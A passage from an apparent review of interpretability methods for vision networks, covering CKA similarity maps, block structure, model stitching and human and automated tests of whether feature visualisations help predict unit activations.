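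The failure occurred even though the comparison used more images than any layer had units. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the widest layers had 16,384 activations per image. But by the estimate $p_2/n$, unrelated layers would still score about 0.33 against a layer that wide, and much less against a narrow one. CCA may therefore have matched many layers to the widest ones instead of to their counterparts, which would also explain why the plain mean was below chance.

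A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers trained to translate English into German, whose layers all have the same width, using 75,804 words and word pieces in place of images. Every measure beat guessing by a wide margin. CCA matched 85% to 95% of the layers correctly and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in each layer they took the activations. CKA's large advantage is thus specific to comparisons like the first, with layers of very different widths and a limited number of images.

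The test also relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth should match. This is plausible for identical architectures, but two networks could develop the same features one layer apart. The test also uses only the ranking of the scores, so a measure can pass even if a score of 0.8 has no definite meaning.

Kornblith and colleagues used linear probes as a separate check on CKA, in a CIFAR-10 network that they made deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 94.1% to 95.0%, but at eight times the original depth it fell to 91.9%. In this deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one by CKA. Probe accuracy stopped rising before the halfway point, so both results suggest that the later layers added little.

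Kornblith and colleagues also found that two networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the class scores, they shared about ten directions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. A high CKA score may therefore reflect only a small part of what a layer encodes, and later studies found that a few dominant directions or images can distort the score.

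## What similarity maps show about ImageNet networks, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA matched the layers of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks better than earlier measures did. Researchers then began to compute CKA for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a map. Much of this work also used CIFAR-10, so some of the best-known findings may not hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

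### Reading a map

The map of a network with $L$ layers is an $L\times L$ grid of coloured cells. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and brighter colours usually mean higher scores. The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so it is always 1. If the colour fades gradually on both sides of the diagonal, each layer changes the representation a little. A large bright square on the diagonal means many consecutive layers have similar representations. A sharp edge means the representation changes abruptly at one layer.

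A map can also compare two networks, with the layers of one as rows and the layers of the other as columns. The brightest square in each row then shows which layer of the second network is most similar to that row's layer in the first.

ResNet maps usually also have a checkerboard pattern. Skip connections make the outputs of neighbouring blocks resemble each other more than they resemble the layers inside the blocks. For a ResNet-62, Kornblith and colleagues therefore also drew separate maps for the block outputs and the layers inside. Later maps often count every normalisation step and ReLU as a layer, so a network with 164 convolutional and fully connected layers can have a map with more than 500 rows.

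### How many images a map needs

Storing the activations of hundreds of layers for a whole dataset takes a great deal of memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, therefore computed CKA from small batches of images. With so few images, the ordinary formula gives scores that are too high. The diagonals of the two dot-product tables hold each image's product with itself, which is never negative, so they agree even if the layers have nothing in common. For two unrelated layers of $p$ independent units with equal variance, CKA on $n$ images comes to about

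$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 512 units, that is 0.67 for a batch of 256 images and 0.05 for 10,000 images.

The remedy is an unbiased estimator. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. The estimator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right)$$

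The estimator's last two terms replace the usual centring, and it averages zero for unrelated layers at any batch size. CKA uses three such estimates, one for the two layers together and one for each layer with itself. Nguyen and colleagues averaged each estimate over many batches before dividing, and proved that these averages converge to the full-dataset values.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used the same method with 10,240 images in batches of 1,024. Using 2,560 images in batches of 128 made no noticeable difference. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA on ImageNet stabilised at 10,000 images, or 10 per class. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mostly on each image's closest neighbours, stabilised at 30,000.

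Measures that first fit a mapping between two systems have the opposite problem, because too few images make the fit worse. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) predicted brain recordings from the activations of vision networks. The prediction scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples used to fit the mapping.

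### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen and colleagues made similarity maps of ResNets with up to 164 layers and up to ten times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-10. The maps of small networks showed little beyond the checkerboard. Those of deep or wide networks also had a large bright square, mostly in the last two of the three stages. Nguyen and colleagues called this square block structure. It appeared in every run of the large networks they compared, although its size and position varied, and it also appeared in wide networks without skip connections.

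Whether a network developed a block depended on its size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues used fewer training images, smaller networks developed blocks too. They did not publish similarity maps for ImageNet, a much larger dataset, so it is unclear whether a ResNet-50 trained on it would have a block.

The blocks come from the first principal component, the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Since CKA gives high-variance components more weight, one large component can outweigh everything else. Suppose two layers share a component that explains half the variance in each. The other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that are uncorrelated between the layers. Then

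$$\text{CKA}=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.5^2/100}\approx0.99$$

Inside the blocks, the first principal component explained much of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it from the activations almost eliminated the bright square, but hardly changed the map in networks without a block.

The layers in a block also seem to add little to the classification. The accuracy of linear probes rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without block structure, but barely improved inside a block. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted several residual blocks from the middle stage of networks with block structure but kept the skip connections, accuracy changed little.

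Outside the blocks, layers at the same relative depth were similar, even across networks of different widths and depths. The blocks differed greatly between training runs. This seems to conflict with maps by Kornblith and colleagues, in which separately trained CIFAR-10 networks became more similar as they got wider. Those networks may have been too small for blocks to form.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues compared only the networks' predictions. They enlarged conv4_x of ResNet-50, either by adding layers (83 in total) or by making it 2.8 times as wide, and trained many copies of each version. The deep networks averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wide ones 77.97%. Yet accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes, when chance alone would produce about 50. These differences were small, with the wide networks doing better on structures and geological formations (74.9% against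 74.6%) and the deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

### The images behind the blocks

A component that dominates many layers but changes with every training run could be noise. To check, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked at the images with the highest activation along this component, much as others had done for single units. In a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, most test images had low values, but a small group had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. The same kind of image dominated throughout the block, which explains why its layers were so similar by CKA.

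Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed the maps without the most dominant 10% of the test images. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.

They also made plain images by copying the top-left pixel of a photograph across the whole frame. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers more strongly than the photograph it came from, while a white one had much less effect. The result was reversed in the network with white dominant images. A plain green image did not strongly activate either network. This is good evidence that the background colour itself matters, because the plain images contain no objects or textures.

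The bright square therefore mainly shows that a few images stand apart from the rest in every layer of the block, not that these layers treat most images alike. The dissimilar blocks in different runs also need not mean that the networks recognise objects differently. Much of the difference could come from a stronger response to blue than to white, and CKA alone could not have revealed this or the role of the few distinct images.

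Changing the kernel doesn't solve the problem. Linear CKA produces especially strong blocks, but versions based on cosine similarity or an RBF kernel are also sensitive to dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing those images eliminated any blocks with every kernel they tried. A simple precaution is to check how the images are distributed along the first component and recompute the map without any that dominate it.

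Changes to training can also prevent blocks. Randomly changing the colours of the training images made the blocks weaker. A penalty on layers whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance eliminated them without lowering accuracy. For a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%, though the penalty may have improved it in some way other than by removing the block. The penalty also made separate training runs more similar.

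### Training data and differences between runs

The amount and quality of the training data can affect the similarity between runs even without dominant images. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of identical networks trained on separate noisy datasets. For a simple network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, they derived the correlation between what the two copies learn:

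$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha\,S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{if } \alpha<1\\[3ex]\dfrac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{if } \alpha>1\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With $S=10$, the correlation is 0.42 at $\alpha=0.5$, falls to 0.09 at $\alpha=0.99$ and rises to 0.91 at $\alpha=2$. More data can therefore make two networks less alike. The correlation is lowest where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise.

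Umar and Laio found a similar dip in simulations with ordinary networks and real data. They measured how well the closest neighbours in one network predict closeness in the other, rather than using CKA, which they consider unsuitable for strongly curved representations. Networks that were more similar did not always make better predictions. A comparison of two architectures therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between repeated runs of each on the same amount of data.

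### ResNets and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, for example of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a vector called a token. In every layer, components called attention heads update each token with information from other tokens, however far apart they are in the image, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. An additional class token collects information for the final classification.

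Raghu and colleagues compared several transformers with ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-152. Most of the networks had been trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, so these are not maps of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In the ResNet maps, the lower and higher layers formed distinct stages with little similarity between them. The transformer maps were much more uniform, and even the lowest and highest layers were fairly similar.

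In the maps between networks, about the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 matched only about the lowest 25 layers of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller transformers. The upper half of the ResNet was similar to roughly the next third of the transformer's layers. The transformer's highest layers did not match any part of the ResNet well.

Raghu and colleagues tested possible reasons for these differences. In the transformers' lowest layers, some attention heads used mostly nearby information and others used information from the whole image. The researchers compared the output of groups of first-layer heads with the lower ResNet layers. Similarity fell as the heads used information from farther away, so access to distant parts of the image does lead to different features. When they trained the larger transformers on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to focus on nearby patches, and the networks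 were much less accurate.

They also trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to those after it, and accuracy dropped by 4 percentage points when the block was in the middle of the network. This supports the idea that skip connections make the transformer maps uniform. But skip connections would also pass along a component dominated by a few images, so these maps would be worth redrawing without any dominant images.

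Some of the contrast comes from how the networks classify images. In the last layers of a standard transformer, each token was most similar to its own patch of the image, whereas positions in the ResNet were much less tied to one place. ResNets average over all positions before classifying. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to average over its tokens in the same way, the tokens also became less tied to their patches.

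### Stitching two networks together

Another way to compare two layers is to replace one with the other and see whether the network still works. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, did this with AlexNet:

1. Take the lower layers of another trained network and the upper layers of AlexNet, and freeze both.
2. Put a small layer of linear filters, the stitching layer, between them.
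3. Train only the stitching layer to classify ImageNet photographs.
4. Compare the combined network's error with AlexNet's.

The lower layers came from networks similar to AlexNet that were trained on ImageNet, on scene photographs from the Places dataset, or on both. AlexNet itself had a top-1 error of 43%. The table shows the error of the combined networks.

| Last layer taken from the other network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on Places |
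|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, because the channels of separately trained networks do not correspond. The later layers were more specialised, as in the transfer experiments by Yosinski and colleagues. Those experiments retrained the upper layers, but here the upper layers stay frozen, so the stitching layer has to produce activations they can already use.

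Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general measure. Let $B_{\le\ell}$ be the lower layers of one network, $A_{>\ell}$ the upper layers of another, and $\mathcal L$ the error. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\;\mathcal L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(A)$$

For convolutional networks, the stitching layer $s$ is a 1 × 1 convolution, which can mix channels but not move information between positions. A more powerful layer might learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they retrained all the upper layers instead of only the stitching layer, the result no longer showed whether the lower layers were trained or random.

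They then compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with three that had learned their features without labels. Stitching added at most about 5 percentage points of error at any layer. In a smaller comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10, stitching added at most 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. The upper layers can evidently use representations that CKA rates as quite different.

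The two methods can disagree because they respond to different changes. The CKA scores in the table compare a layer before and after each change. The second row assumes that the layer has 512 independent units and that the added units have the same variance. The last row uses the earlier example with four images and two units.

| Change to the lower network's output | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
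| Shuffle the grid positions in the same way for every image | 1, if each position has its own column | A 1 × 1 convolution cannot undo it |
| Add 1,000 units with random activations | 0.58 | The stitching layer can ignore them |
| Triple one unit | 0.78 | The stitching layer can undo it |

Stitching can also show which of two layers is better, because the result depends on which network supplies the lower layers. Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, and the stitched network performed better than the one trained on 10,000. CKA cannot show which layer is better because it gives the same score in both directions.

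However, a low penalty does not prove that two layers encode the same things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the lower part ended at a much later layer than the one it replaced. A late layer has already largely separated the classes, so the stitching layer may only have to turn each class into some pattern that the upper layers recognise, even if that pattern is unlike their usual input.

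One safeguard is to fit the stitching layer to the activations it replaces instead of to the class labels. Lenc and Vedaldi tried both approaches in a related experiment, where a linear layer was trained to compensate for turning the photographs upside down. From conv3 on, fitting the activations reproduced them more closely, but training on the labels gave a much lower classification error. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) applies both approaches to stitched networks and includes feature visualisations of the resulting channels to compare with the originals.

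### Testing the measures

CKA can fall even when the network's behaviour is unchanged, since the next layer's weights can cancel the effect of tripling a unit's output. It can also stay high when a layer loses information that matters. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed this with BERT, a language model, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, from the smallest up, and compared the reduced layer with the original. They counted the change as detectable once the measured distance exceeded that between two BERT models trained from different random starts. They tracked the loss of information with a linear probe for sentence sentiment, which was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for chance.

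| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA reacted soonest but failed another test. Layer 7 of one BERT model was closer under PWCCA to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model trained from a different random initialisation. CKA distinguished the layers better.

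The orthogonal Procrustes distance did reasonably well on both tests. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. For centred representations scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1,

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=2-2\sum_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. CKA is based on the sum of their squares, which gives large shared directions much more influence. In the earlier example, where two layers share only one component with half of the variance, CKA is 0.99. The Procrustes distance is 1, halfway between identical layers (0) and completely unrelated ones (2).

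Ding and colleagues then ran larger tests, which also included 100 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. A good measure should give larger distances between representations that differ more in probe accuracy, or between networks that differ more in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. The Procrustes distance performed consistently well, but in one group of tests on unfamiliar data no measure did significantly better than chance.

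*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, tests whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy between networks. Accuracy is a coarse standard because the wide and deep ImageNet networks had almost the same average accuracy but differed on hundreds of classes. Other tests in *ReSi* use groups of networks designed to differ in known ways and do not rely on the networks' outputs.

### Equal scores with different units

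A rotation can change what every unit responds to and leave CKA at exactly 1. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, looked for a similar effect in trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, 20 with the usual objective and 20 with an extra term that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy.

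The specialised networks were as similar to the ordinary ones as the ordinary ones were to each other, with a CKA score of 0.976 in both cases. RSA and a Procrustes score did not differ significantly between the two comparisons either. However, many units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits, while most units in the specialised networks responded strongly to a single digit. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28.2% accuracy, compared with 31.8%).

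Bertram and colleagues propose comparing units as well as images. They describe each unit by its responses to all the images, so that units with similar responses lie close together. They then measure how well the distances between units in one network can be matched to those in another. This similarity fell from 0.958 between ordinary networks to 0.502 between ordinary and specialised ones. A large drop is unsurprising, because the additional training term changed exactly what the measure compares. We don't yet know how useful the measure is for ImageNet classifiers, where nobody has arranged the units in advance.

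## Tests of whether feature visualisations can be trusted, 2020 to 2026

Two networks can have almost the same similarity scores even if their units respond to different things. Researchers still describe the units themselves mainly with optimised images and photographs that strongly activate them. For more than a decade, they judged the optimised images by eye. From 2020, they tested whether these images help people predict how a unit will respond to a new photograph, and whether a network processes them the same way as photographs.

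### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested images made for InceptionV1 with the 2017 procedure of Olah and colleagues. Each trial was about one unit:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible.
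2. Between them are two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's range and one from the bottom.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that activates the unit strongly, and then learns the answer.

The reference images were either optimised images or photographs, and a control condition had none. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks did the task for 45 units from all nine Inception modules. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without any references. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units, the scores were 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Photographs helped more in most layers, and even a single photograph was better than a single optimised image (73% against 65%).

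Lay people did as well as experts. Units selected for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so the published examples may be fairly typical. But the test included only nine selected units, too few to reveal a small difference.

People therefore learn something about a unit from optimised images, but less than they learn from photographs, which require no optimisation. Part of the gap may come from the task. If all nine reference photographs show dogs, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, ears or the lawn behind them. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of an explanation is to predict how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but a high score in this task doesn't show that people know which part of the photograph the unit responds to.

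The optimised images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When the researchers stopped the optimisation once activations matched those from the photographs, the images showed hardly anything meaningful. Much of what a viewer recognises in an optimised image therefore appears only at activations that no photograph produces.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

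Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If so, someone who has seen the optimised images should be able to tell which part of a photograph activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

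The experiment covered 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers, and the main results for each kind of reference image come from 50 workers who passed the attention checks. The reference images included optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do without using any information about the unit.

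| Rule or reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rule: choose the copy in which the main object is less covered | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the square covers the less varied region | 63% |
| People without reference images | 60% |
| People with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| People with optimised images | 68% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, calls the improvement in people's predictions the utility of an explanation:

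$$U=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{without explanation})$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a measure of utility, which in this task is 0.08 for the optimised images and 0.06 to 0.07 for photographs. The difference is not statistically significant.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The fixed square is a more serious limitation, because it may cover only part of the relevant feature or cover other things as well. In some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. Still, this was the task in which optimised images should have had an advantage over photographs, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence of one.

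### Larger networks and harder photographs

InceptionV1 is small and old, and a larger network might have enough units to represent each feature with a separate one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore repeated the first task with nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. The researchers tested 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

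With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer were somewhat harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not score higher on the more accurate networks. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

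In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tested them. Scores for optimised images also tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. This decline may be due more to the images than to the units, because earlier researchers had tuned the 2017 procedure mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann's team adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but kept the rest of the procedure. They did not test optimised images for the transformers because no accepted method existed. A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input scored clearly better with optimised images than an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful.

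A layer's position was only weakly related to how easy its units were to interpret. The exceptions were a ResNet and a transformer, both trained to match images with text, whose later layers were easier to interpret than their early ones.

All these scores are for photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. For two ResNets, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile, a level that some 12,800 training images exceed. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with optimised images fell almost to chance, so for these ResNets optimised images gave very little information about anything but the strongest responses. In 15 units of InceptionV1 that the researchers inspected, the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, which suggests that the most extreme photographs do not form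 a separate group with a feature of their own.

### An automated measure

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new photographs. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the probability of a correct answer is

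$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big([s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)]-[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)]\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ is the only part fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The scores of individual units correlated at 0.80 with the human results. With about 30 answers per unit, random variation alone would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the measure's predictions on 236 new people, using the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. As predicted, people did much better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

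The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, and the same relationship appeared during training. The 2023 study, which compared nine networks, had found no clear relationship for photographs. The 835 networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation does not show that accuracy itself makes units harder to interpret.

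Within networks, a layer's position and width both affected its score. Brendel Group's online supplement, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that fully connected and convolutional layers mostly scored higher than normalisation layers. This can't be a general rule for batch normalisation. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another, so the same images stay at the two extremes when it directly follows a convolutional layer. The gap therefore probably comes from other kinds of normalisation, or from normalisation in other places.

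The measure uses photographs as references, so these results apply to units, not to optimised images. It gives higher scores to units whose top photographs look alike. A unit that responds to one small detail in otherwise very different photographs would score low, even if a person could describe the detail in a few words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures of how clearly a unit's images share a theme and whether they have several themes, and compares these measures with human judgements.

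### Following an image through the layers

People might do badly in tests with optimised images because the images are hard to read, even if they show the right features. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, avoided this problem by using a test without human participants. They reasoned that if an optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

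They tested this on the class outputs of InceptionV1, because the correct feature for a hidden unit is unknown, whereas the "cat" output should respond to cats. They randomly chose ten classes, made ten images for each with the 2017 procedure, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer $l$, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

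- $r_l^{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class
- $r_l^{\text{diff}}$ for two photographs of different classes
- $r_l^{\text{vis}}$ for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class

They then rescaled the last of these:

$$\tilde r_l=\frac{r_l^{\text{vis}}-r_l^{\text{diff}}}{r_l^{\text{same}}-r_l^{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to a photograph of a cat as another photograph of a cat is. A value of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of an aeroplane is. For example, if the three averages in a layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the result would be 0.2.

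The curve stays near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rises only in the last third. The flat part includes middle layers where, according to Olah and colleagues, units already respond to parts of objects such as wheels. If the optimised image contained the parts the network uses to recognise the class, those layers should respond to it somewhat as they do to photographs. They don't, so the network reaches a high class score for the image through largely different processing, and the image doesn't show how ordinary photographs produce that score.

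Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar kind of image would fail in this way. They recomputed the two baselines with photographs from NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same class were still processed much more alike than an ImageNet photograph and its optimised image, except in the last few layers. The results were the same with two other measures of correlation.

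The flat start of the curve is weaker evidence than the middle. In the earliest layers, activations for two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike than those for a cat and an aeroplane, so the denominator is small and the result is unstable. The researchers left out layers where the denominator was below 0.01. They also compared activations at every position of the grid, so an image with several cats in unusual places could score low even if it activated the right units. Objects vary in position in photographs too, which lowers the same-class baseline, but repeating the test with activations averaged over positions would help to show how much position affects the scores.

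More importantly, the test covers only images optimised for class outputs in one network. An image optimised for a curve detector in mixed3b passes through far fewer layers and might match photographs much better.

Passing the test would not prove that an image is right either. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow has no effect on the unit.

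Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its optimised images become misleading while its accuracy on photographs hardly changes.

### What the most activating image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when optimised images are certain to be informative. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns an activation to every possible image. At best, optimisation finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Anyone who knows the two values can predict the midpoint for every new image $x$ and be wrong by at most half the range:

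$$\Big|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\Big|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee an error below half the range, even for someone who knows that $f$ is a neural network. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two values for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

Two units can have the same feature visualisations but respond differently to other images. For example, if an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, one unit could output $x_1$ and another $1-x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so a search for maximising and minimising images can return the same two images for both units. But for the image (1, 1), the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

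| What is known about the unit | Can the images guarantee a good prediction of its activation? | Can they guarantee whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| Its activation changes with the image by no more than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
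| It is a weighted sum with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but optimised images can still work for particular units, so it does not contradict the 82% that people scored with them. Training on photographs may tend to produce units for which people guess correctly, but nobody has worked out how often it does. The same reasoning applies to the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since they also describe only the top of its range. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far either kind of image can be relied on. In the 2023 study, success depended heavily on how extreme the photographs were.

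The theory suggests that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). The straightness of the whole search path showed no relationship with the score, so this evidence is preliminary.

### Optimised images as a source of hypotheses

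Defenders of feature visualisation reply that it was meant to suggest hypotheses for other evidence to test. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding", and the case for curve detectors rests on six kinds of evidence besides optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using optimised images for exploration but not confirmation, and always together with other methods such as photographs from the dataset.

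The reply is convincing where someone has done the further tests. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, used a flowery blanket to confirm that a unit responds to the flowers in its optimised images. Hypotheses can be useful even if most of them fail, and none of the experiments with people measured how often the images lead to a discovery that photographs would have missed. But the reply doesn't support the stronger claim that optimisation isolates causes, which the experiment with covered photographs tested. In that experiment, optimised images and photographs together helped no more than either alone.

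Newer methods have been tested mainly in other ways. The methods of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published results on either the human prediction tasks or the comparison by layer. Zhou and colleagues asked raters how clear the meaning of their images was, but a rater can find an image clear and still be wrong about what activates the unit.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, change the direction of the search instead. When passing the signal back to the pixels, they replace the ReLU's all-or-nothing gate with a gradual one, so that weakly inactive units still pass on some of it. Starting from a photograph, five to ten steps are enough to add recognisable features of a chosen class, such as an ostrich's neck and beak. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, their rule beat the ordinary gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons on automatic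 measures. These measures test, for example, whether an explanation is stable under small changes to the photograph, but they do not test whether it helps a person predict the network's response.

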